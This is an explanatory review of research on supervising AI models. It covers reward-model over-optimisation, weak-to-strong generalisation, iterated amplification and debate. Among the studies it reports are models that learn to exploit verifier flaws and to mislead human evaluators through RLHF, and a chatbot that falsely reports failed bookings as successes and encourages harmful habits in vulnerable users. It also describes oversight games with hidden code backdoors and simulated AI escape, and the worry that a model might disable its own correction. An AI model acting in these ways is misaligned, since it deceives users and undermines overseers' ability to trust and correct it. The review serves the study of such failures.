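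Wolf and colleagues tested repeated collection in a simulation with four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the language model had 410 million parameters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. But the gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant they tested. In every round, the scores from the reward model trained on these comparisons drifted away from the judge's once the language model had moved far enough.

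The best variant pooled the comparisons from all rounds, as DAgger does, and restarted the language model from its original version each round. Training the reward model on only the latest comparisons also worked much better than stopping after one round. It had no more data than in the first round, so the improvement probably came from using newer judgements. Pooling seems to help further mostly by adding data, because sampling from all rounds, with no more comparisons than in a single round, worked only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone.

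Continuing from the previous round's language model gave the worst results. An over-optimised model often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, partly because its responses had become less varied and gave reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from. This is a problem for the prediction by Gao and colleagues, which depends on each round starting where the last one stopped. Restarting avoids the damage, but the model then has to repeat the earlier optimisation in every round, so the distances no longer accumulate across rounds.

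The models were small, and larger reward models did better. The simulation was also too optimistic in one respect, because its judge was correct by definition in every round, whereas people may misjudge an improved model's responses.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

New judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so several recent methods try to get more from existing ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the language model has become more likely to write. If a response has become five times as likely, it counts about five times as much. This clearly improved results in summarising and chat. Because the method only reweights responses that people have already judged, it should help less as the model moves towards text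 that is missing from the data.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the language model's current internal activations, so that its scores can reflect how the language model has changed. The paper reports better results with little extra computation.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model in training is a judge that writes critiques of responses, and a second model scores the critiques. The critiques change during training, so the second model's scores can become unreliable. The paper therefore updates the second model at every step on new critiques, using the part of the data that has human feedback, before it scores the rest. This is closer to DAgger than the other two methods are because the labelled states change with the learner, although the human feedback itself does not change.

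A reward model does not always get worse as the language model changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on a judge's estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct, then checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the model did not learn to exploit the judge, even though the judge had not been calibrated on the model's answers. But 100 steps is a short run, and whether an answer matches a key is a much narrower question than which of two responses people would prefer.

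## What if the learner is more capable than its overseer?

A learner can become better than the overseer that labels its work if the overseer's mistakes are hard to predict. If the mistakes follow a simple pattern, the learner tends to copy them. If the learner can raise its score by causing the overseer to make mistakes, training can make a rare mistake common. New labels on the states the learner reaches don't necessarily help, because a less capable overseer may get those wrong too.

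*Random* errors don't depend on what the learner wrote, as when a grader occasionally presses the wrong button, and collecting more labels averages them out. *Systematic* errors depend on the content. A grader who never checks units will miss every wrong unit, and asking that grader again will produce the same label. Errors *selected by the learner's search* are scores that are too high, and they become more common because training favours high-scoring answers, as in RLHF.

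Suppose an overseer overrates 1% of outputs at random and scores them above all the others. A learner that writes one output has a 1% chance of writing an overrated one. If it writes 100 and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps an overrated one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 outputs, the chance is 99%. The overseer's error rate is still 1%, but it has misjudged most of the outputs that the learner keeps.

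An overseer's scoring mistake does more lasting harm if the overseer would repeat it. If the overseer would score the same output correctly on a second look, the learner gains little from producing similar outputs. But if the overseer overrates every output with a certain feature, the learner gets a high score whenever it uses that feature, so training makes the feature more common. This selection contributes to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

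### Students that outdo their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They could not test this directly, so they used a small language model to supervise a large one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. The large model then trained on those labels, and they compared it with a copy that had trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

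(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, an effect Burns and colleagues call *weak-to-strong generalisation*. On 22 language tasks, even students with very weak supervisors recovered more than 20% of the performance gap between their supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. The largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. The results were worst for reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10%.

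One explanation is that a large pretrained model already has much of the ability the task requires, so the labels only need to specify the task. Averaging out random errors in the labels can also help. If 30% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong at random, the student minimises its log loss by giving each right answer a probability of 70%, so it gets every question right if it always picks the likelier answer.

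This does not work for errors that the student can predict. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor was a simple model that used some of the student's features, the student could reproduce all of its mistakes and hardly improved on it. In an extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt, and students recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap instead of about 20%.

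When the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels, raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain was much smaller when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate their overseers' mistakes more easily than the students in their experiments did. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may predict human mistakes well, whereas their students had little basis for predicting a small language model's mistakes. Their experiments also involved single decisions, such as a yes-or-no answer or the first move of a chess puzzle. A student's mistake never changed the next state it faced, so the results don't show how well these gains hold up when errors can compound.

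### When students copy the errors

A student that matches its supervisor's labels perfectly cannot beat them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) starts from a bound that makes this precise:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels after training, and ε is a remainder that is small only under certain conditions. Disagreement does not always help, since a student can also disagree with correct labels. Analyses of this type often assume realizability, meaning that the student could represent the truth exactly.

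Something therefore has to stop the student from learning the errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theories: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training penalises complicated fits more heavily, or training stops before it has absorbed the errors. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, which suggests why stopping early could matter.

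Asking the overseer for more labels can therefore harm the learner, because the extra labels contain more examples of the overseer's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on a supervisor's labels should teach the learner to imitate the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes.

A less accurate supervisor can sometimes be the better one. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A supervisor that is wrong 10% of the time in an easily learned way could be worse than one that is wrong 20% of the time at random. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%, and attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the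 other lacks. Two models with similar training would gain less from each other.

Biased data is a common source of easily learned errors. If nearly every photograph of a cow in a dataset shows grass, a supervisor may rely on the grass to label cows, and its student can learn the same shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies such cases and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, which should help only if its confident answers are mostly right. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead tries to learn which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. It cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the examples differ from those the teacher was trained on. States that a learner has reached by itself are likely to differ in this way.

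### Noise to average out or a target to find

In these experiments the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, so the student cannot search for the supervisor's mistakes. A model in reinforcement learning can, because it chooses which answers to submit. Much of the evidence on this comes from training with *verifiers*, which are programs or models that mark each answer right or wrong.

On one view, a verifier's errors are noise that slows training without changing where it leads. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a verifier's accuracy as

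J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates. If a verifier's errors are random and its J is above zero, correct answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so training moves in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

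On the other view, training leads the learner to exploit its overseer's errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added chosen flaws to a perfect verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the verifier instead accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. In one example, it gave −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

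When the rewarded word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but every response with that opening got full marks, so correct answers earned no more than wrong ones. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues found that the verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, because a model that rarely writes the trigger at first may write it constantly later.

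The two views apply to different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit cause an intermediate amount of harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that mistakes in real answer keys are often systematic, so experiments with random flips understate the harm. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes lowered its average score by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were intended to be wrong.

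A more capable learner may be better at finding its overseer's errors, and its own wrong answers may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That test did not involve reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether a learner would come to exploit this weakness during training. In another case, a learner did come to exploit a model judge's preference for phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:".

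### Training that misleads people

A person would reject an answer consisting only of "Thought Process:", but might accept a well-argued wrong one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

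For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Paid evaluators then judged the models' answers from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version wrote each answer. They had 3 minutes for each passage question and 10 minutes for each program. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

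| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers, more often accepting them with 100% confidence on the passage questions and 75% confidence on the programs. After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

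*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) traced much of this to flaws in the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before passing them to the model and left them out of the reward models' input entirely. In most cases the model could not have worked out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter, so it seems to have learned to guess and then argue well.

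They then gave the full passage to both the learner and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall during training, so the missing passage does not explain the whole difference. They repeated only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. In a reply, the original researchers argued that limiting the information was realistic because people often lack the time to check a long source.

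The measurements still show that people can get worse at judging a model after it trains on a flawed reward. They are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. They also hardly test a learner that knows more than its overseer, because the evaluators could consult the whole passage and the model had seen only a fragment.

Other experiments with different designs have found similar results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

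In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error. In simulated therapy conversations, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, it learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving the others ordinary advice. An overseer who checked a random sample of conversations would see few problems. These users were easier to recognise than real ones might be, because their descriptions in the simulation hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

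### Helping the overseer judge

If people cannot judge an answer unaided, other models might help them. A *critic* is a model that points out possible flaws in an answer. In the pens example, it could direct the overseer to the line "8 × 3 = 18", so the overseer would need to check only that product. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them after reading the exchange. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in a persuasive argument alone, but the opposing model is more likely to win if it points the flaw out.

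Both methods try to repair labels on hard states, and both depend on flaws being easier to check than to find. That is plausible for a multiplication error or a program that fails on a particular input. It is less plausible when the flaw is a matter of judgement, or when checking it requires knowledge the overseer lacks. A critic can also raise false objections, which the overseer has to recognise. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance has not tested it against subtle, misleading errors. Another form of help divides a hard question into easier ones, as iterated amplification does.

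Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the oversight. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess, so that

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

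They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. A 400-point gap there means people would prefer the stronger model's responses about 10 times out of 11, though the gap between the same two models in a particular game may be larger or smaller. In debate, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In the game of hiding flaws in programs, the Houdini gained more from general ability than the Guard did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked.

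Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to analyse a nested scheme, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Adding steps makes the gap between successive models smaller, but it also adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed. The best number of steps depends on the game. The table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps when the final model is 400 points above the first Guard.

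| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one disguised opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping, while another model narrates | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the others. The estimates fall further when the final model is stronger.

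The games capture a contest between an overseer and a more capable opponent, and they show that the advantage depends heavily on the task. But Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the chain's success from them as if the steps were independent. A mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. The models were also told to play a role. Describing an escape to a narrator is far easier than carrying one out, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. In debate, real models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

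No model learned from the Guard's verdicts either. The nested scheme treats a model as trustworthy once its overseer wins, but in practice a developer would have to train the model on many thousands of judgements. That training could still be useful with an overseer that is right only 60% of the time, if its errors were random, and could fail with one that is right 99% of the time, if the stronger model learned to produce the outputs it misjudges.

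## Do errors accumulate from round to round in iterated amplification?

Errors can accumulate, because each round's model helps produce the labels for the next. In small experiments on puzzles with exact answers, accuracy fell only slightly with each extra level of difficulty. When OpenAI researchers used a similar method to summarise whole books, mistakes in the early summaries carried through to the final ones. Predictions for harder questions depend largely on whether copies of a model make the same mistakes and whether anyone notices them.

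### How the scheme works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that a person can neither demonstrate nor judge unaided. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again, into construction, maintenance and disruption. Training proceeds as follows:

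1. A human, H, receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model, X, answers the subquestion. H can then ask more, each to another copy.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. The improved X answers the subquestions in the next round.

The human H and the copies of the model X together form the overseer, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X). X begins by answering at random, so at first H can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers, and H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions. If each question has ten subquestions, an answer after three rounds reflects the work of about 1,000 people at the lowest level, although X gives it in one step.

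The overseer therefore improves along with the learner and should always stay slightly ahead of it. The overseer does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them.

To save the human's time, a second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. H′ then produces most of the labels for X in H's place.

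### Two ways to leave the labelled data

X can leave its labelled data when it has to answer a subquestion unlike anything it trained on. A model trained only to compare whole transit designs may not have learned how often trains break down, yet H's answer may depend on it. So the training questions must cover the subquestions, their own subquestions, and so on.

Christiano and colleagues chose their training questions with this in mind. One of their tasks asks where an item ends up after k repetitions of a fixed shuffle, with k between 2 and 63. The answer for 40 shuffles comes from two questions about 20 shuffles, each of which is answered from two questions about 10. If they had drawn k uniformly, 52% of the questions would have had a k of 32 or more and only 3% a k of 2 or 3, although all the other answers ultimately depend on the answers for 2 and 3. They instead drew 20% of the questions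 from each of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63.

For realistic tasks, they leave the system's designer to find a suitable mixture. Christiano has also suggested collecting the subquestions that come up when the amplified system works on questions people care about. This applies DAgger's approach to questions instead of driving positions.

H′ also leaves its labelled data because it has to predict how H would respond to X's answers, and those answers change as X learns. H ignores X's early answers, which are mostly nonsense, but relies on later ones, which are mostly right. If H′ trained only on early transcripts, it would not learn how H uses a good answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting transcripts of H working with the current X and retraining H′ on them.

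They also slowed the changes in X's answers to the overseer's subquestions by using an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training batches instead of its latest weights. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

### Five puzzles and a perfect expert

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles, with a short program in place of the human. The last column shows how often they called this program during training.

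| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point nearer the labelled one, then ask about that | 20,000 |
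| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

X learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on tens of millions of correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Learning to split a question took far fewer examples than learning to answer it, which would matter a great deal if a person had to supply the examples.

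For the shuffling task, Christiano and colleagues also measured accuracy at each depth, meaning the number of times k has to be halved. Their results had this order:

X at depth d + 1 < Amplify^H′(X) at depth d + 1 < X at depth d.

The right-hand gap arises because the overseer needs several correct answers from X at one depth to give one correct answer at the next. The left-hand gap arises because X imitates the overseer imperfectly. Suppose X is right 99% of the time at the lowest depth, its errors are independent, and it copies the overseer perfectly. If the overseer called X twice per level, X's accuracy would fall to 98% at the second depth and 85% at the fifth.

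The observed gap between X at one depth and the overseer at the next was small. X probably lost so little because it kept training on the easier questions while it learned the harder ones. Its errors at the lower depths kept shrinking, which improved the labels that depended on its answers there. Training also moved on to larger puzzles only once X predicted at least 85% of its labels correctly.

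The program could also catch some of X's mistakes. In the shortest-path task, it queried X for the first point on the route and then checked whether that point was directly connected to the start. If it was not, the program returned a question mark instead of building on the wrong answer. It could check this because basic facts, such as whether two points are directly connected, came straight from the puzzle and were always right.

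A person would be a less reliable overseer because, unlike the program, a person can misread an answer, lose patience or believe a plausible mistake. The program also always knew a correct way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore did not test whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it. They also expect many important applications to use reinforcement learning on a reward derived from the amplified overseer, whereas X learned by copying answers.

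### How a 1% failure rate becomes 63%

Christiano had pointed out in 2016 that combining many copies of a model can make the result less reliable than any one of them. Suppose X fails on 1% of questions, a single failure ruins the final answer, and H makes ten calls to X. The failure rate of the amplified system is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If the next X copies this system perfectly, it fails on 9.6% of questions, and at least one of ten calls to it fails 63% of the time. A third round raises the rate above 99.9%. The number of calls behind an answer grows tenfold each round and has the same role as the horizon in ordinary imitation.

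Christiano's remedy is to restore reliability between rounds. The simplest version asks three copies each subquestion and takes the majority answer. With independent failures at a rate p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which turns 1% into 0.03%. Ten such votes fail only 0.3% of the time, so the system ends the round more reliable than the model it started with, at the cost of 30 calls instead of 10.

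| | Ten single answers | Ten majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| After two rounds | 63% | 0.03% |

Whether errors accumulate depends on the starting failure rate and on how many failures each distillation adds. If distillation adds none and a task relies on ten majority votes of three answers each, a failure rate above about 3.5% grows from round to round, and a lower one shrinks. If each distillation adds half a percentage point, a model that starts at 1% settles at about 0.6%. If each adds a full point, the failure rate keeps rising instead of settling at a low level.

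### When the copies fail together

The vote relies on two copies rarely failing on the same question, but copies of one model have the same weights and the same gaps in their training, so they may well fail together. If half of the 1% failure rate comes from questions that every copy gets wrong, voting reduces the rate only to 0.51%, and the chance that at least one of ten votes fails is 5%. Voting does harm on some questions. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

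Christiano's argument is about failures in which chance decides whether a whole copy is sound or faulty, whatever the question. He treats inputs that reliably cause failures as a separate problem, called *security amplification*. A model that has learned "8 × 3 = 18" has this second problem, so asking it three times would not help.

Open-ended questions make voting harder even when failures are independent, because there may be no single right answer for the copies to agree on. Christiano therefore has three copies discuss the question, propose one action each, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. This helps only if sound copies can recognise a good proposal. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot tell them apart, the failure rate stays at 1%.

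On a long task, the group may follow one copy's plan without the others understanding it well enough to continue if that copy later fails. To avoid this, the copies would need to agree on a shared plan that any of them could carry out. A faulty copy that is much more capable than the others could also sway the discussion. And criticising one another leaves the copies less time to work on the problem, so each gain in reliability reduces capability somewhat. Christiano considered it plausible, but not certain, that the two steps together could improve both reliability and capability.

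### Can the model become more reliable than its overseer?

These calculations assume that X copies its overseer's failures at the same rate. Richard Möhn, whose project Christiano funded, tested this by adding failures to the overseer in the code from the 2018 puzzle experiments. Using a tiny model on easy tasks, Möhn found that X learned to be more reliable than its overseer.

This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that a student can average out random errors in its labels. In the original experiments, by contrast, X was always less accurate than its overseer, perhaps because the overseer's errors came from X's own mistakes on subquestions. Those mistakes are probably more systematic than failures that a researcher inserts.

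Möhn called the result encouraging but said that the experiment offered few insights overall and that mistakes in the set-up had made some of the other results useless. Distillation may reduce the failure rate in some conditions, but the project ended before Möhn ran the planned experiments with reinforcement learning, so there is little evidence about which conditions those are.

### Summaries of summaries

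Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of a related scheme, on a task without exact answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program divided each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three levels of combining.

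People provided example summaries and comparisons for the individual steps. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average, so judging complete summaries would have cost over 50 times as much per label. Unlike in iterated amplification, the way the task was split was fixed, and the model never learned to summarise a book in one step, so it went through every level each time and could make new mistakes at each.

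The model's inputs above the lowest level were summaries that an earlier model had written. Once training had improved the model, it wrote different summaries of the passages, so the inputs it created for itself no longer matched those in its training data. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a term introduced by Krueger and colleagues, and say it was worst near the top. They did not measure the shift systematically, but they found that more training on the passages generally improved the summaries one level up, so they trained the lower levels first.

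A more basic weakness of the labels was that labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, summarised this as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeller one level up would see a proposal of marriage in the input and should approve a summary that repeats it, even though the original passage describes only a request to dance.

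Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers and models consult the original text, which might have stopped such errors from accumulating. But the models of the time could not read enough text at once, and consulting the original would have complicated the labellers' work.

Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, not seen in training. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored clearly lower than the output of any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors from every level adding up. Summarising probably removes some errors too, because each step keeps only a fraction of the text. If each of a book's 200 passage summaries independently had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, 87% of books would have at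 least one, but many of these mistakes would concern details that the final summary leaves out.

Training on every level did not improve performance on whole books. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labellers agreed less often when the input summaries were less coherent, so errors at lower levels may have made the labels at higher levels less reliable. This does not fully explain the result, since the last model scored worse at every level, and Wu and colleagues could not rule out chance or a bug.

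### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2018 Christiano offered a prize of $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach would fail. *Prize for probable problems* lists, among the possible dealbreakers, kinds of error that amplification makes worse and researchers cannot easily control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a detailed argument of this type the same year.

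Yudkowsky expects training to produce a model that mostly behaves as its labels indicate, but with unseen irregularities, which he calls "squiggles". Image classifiers, for example, can give an absurd answer for a picture that looks ordinary to a person. Random tests rarely find these cases, but a capable system that searches for effective plans produces unusual inputs and may run into them often. The distilled model becomes part of the next overseer, so its irregularities can affect the next set of labels, and the next distillation adds irregularities of its own.

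Yudkowsky also doubts that a group of well-meaning copies will itself be well-meaning. If each copy sees only a small piece of a problem, none of them may understand what the group is doing well enough to object. One of the prize-winning comments raised a similar concern about security. Giving each copy very little to read makes it harder to mislead any one of them, but the system could still carry out harmful instructions hidden in its input, and the copies would be less likely to notice because each sees so little.

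Christiano replied that the model would train on the strange inputs that the system actually produces, rather than first meeting them after training on ordinary ones, and would keep training as they changed. He expects this to keep the total error low, much as regret guarantees do for simpler learners. Those inputs are the learner's own states, so his reply answers the part of Yudkowsky's objection that concerns learner-induced shift.

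It does not deal with an error so harmful that it must never happen, such as a model disabling the process that would correct it. Christiano agreed that this is the harder problem. He hopes that avoiding such errors does not require a perfect copy of a human, because a model could stay well away from anything irreversible even if it made many ordinary mistakes. The amplified overseer, which is more capable than the model it is training, would look for inputs on which that model might behave disastrously.

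The disagreement is then about whether the overseer would find them. One commenter objected that an overseer could be good at this on average and still miss the flaw in the particular model it was checking. Christiano answered that checking the current model would make up about half of the overseer's work, so if it failed at that, its average performance would be poor. But a failure lowers the measured average only if the judge of these checks detects it, and in his scheme the judge is another amplified version of the same model. If both versions miss the same flaws, the measured average could be good even though the overseer's actual performance was poor.

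Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI alignment is the kind of problem whose solutions keep working as models become more capable. He believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't. The puzzle experiments do little to settle this disagreement, because they measured accuracy on randomly generated puzzles and nobody searched for the rare inputs on which X might fail badly.

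### Models that learn from their predecessors

Later experiments have tested whether repeatedly copying a model strengthens its quirks. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it was at least 15 points stronger on a 100-point scale than at the start.

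With ordinary supervised training, in which every round restarted from the same original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 amplified the trait. Amplification was also fragile, as superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but almost disappeared with 26. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and by the end of one series it was little except lucky emojis.

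Traits did grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model and used DPO to prefer that model's responses to the original model's. They mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. Wolf and colleagues also got their worst RLHF results when they continued from the previous round's model. Wu and colleagues avoided doing so because, when they trained a model repeatedly with reinforcement learning, its outputs became less varied and it came to favour summaries that began with somebody "reflecting".

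These results count against the idea that imitation must magnify every flaw, but they only partly test Yudkowsky's argument. Roe and colleagues looked for traits that they had planted and knew how to measure. Fading would also be a failure for a trait that people wanted to keep, such as a willingness to accept correction.

*Model collapse* is a related effect in which models trained on their predecessors' text gradually lose its rarer content. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and each model trains on 1,000 texts by the previous model and reproduces their frequencies exactly. A phrase missing from one training set will be missing from all later ones, so the chance that it has disappeared rises from 37% at the first set to 84% by the tenth.

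Sampling alone can cause model collapse, even if nobody makes a mistake. In iterated amplification, the model does not merely copy its predecessor, because H contributes something new in each round and the target is supposed to improve. But rare kinds of subquestion could disappear in much the same way if earlier models generated all the training questions.

### What changes when something checks the result

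Developers now often combine reinforcement learning with distillation. DeepSeek, for example, trained specialist models by reinforcement learning and distilled them into one model. The combination resembles iterated amplification because one step finds better behaviour than the model would normally produce, and the next trains a model to produce it directly. Christiano and colleagues compare iterated amplification to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It looks ahead through many possible moves, trains a network to predict the moves this search selects, and then searches again with the better network.

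In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine who won, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics, an answer key determines which answers are right. If a model trained this way calculates 8 × 3 as 18, the resulting price won't match a correct answer key and won't be rewarded, however many earlier versions made the same mistake. In iterated amplification, H, the human overseer, might accept 18 from one of the copies of the model, and the wrong price would become a label. The scheme has no outside check because Christiano and colleagues designed it for questions that have none.

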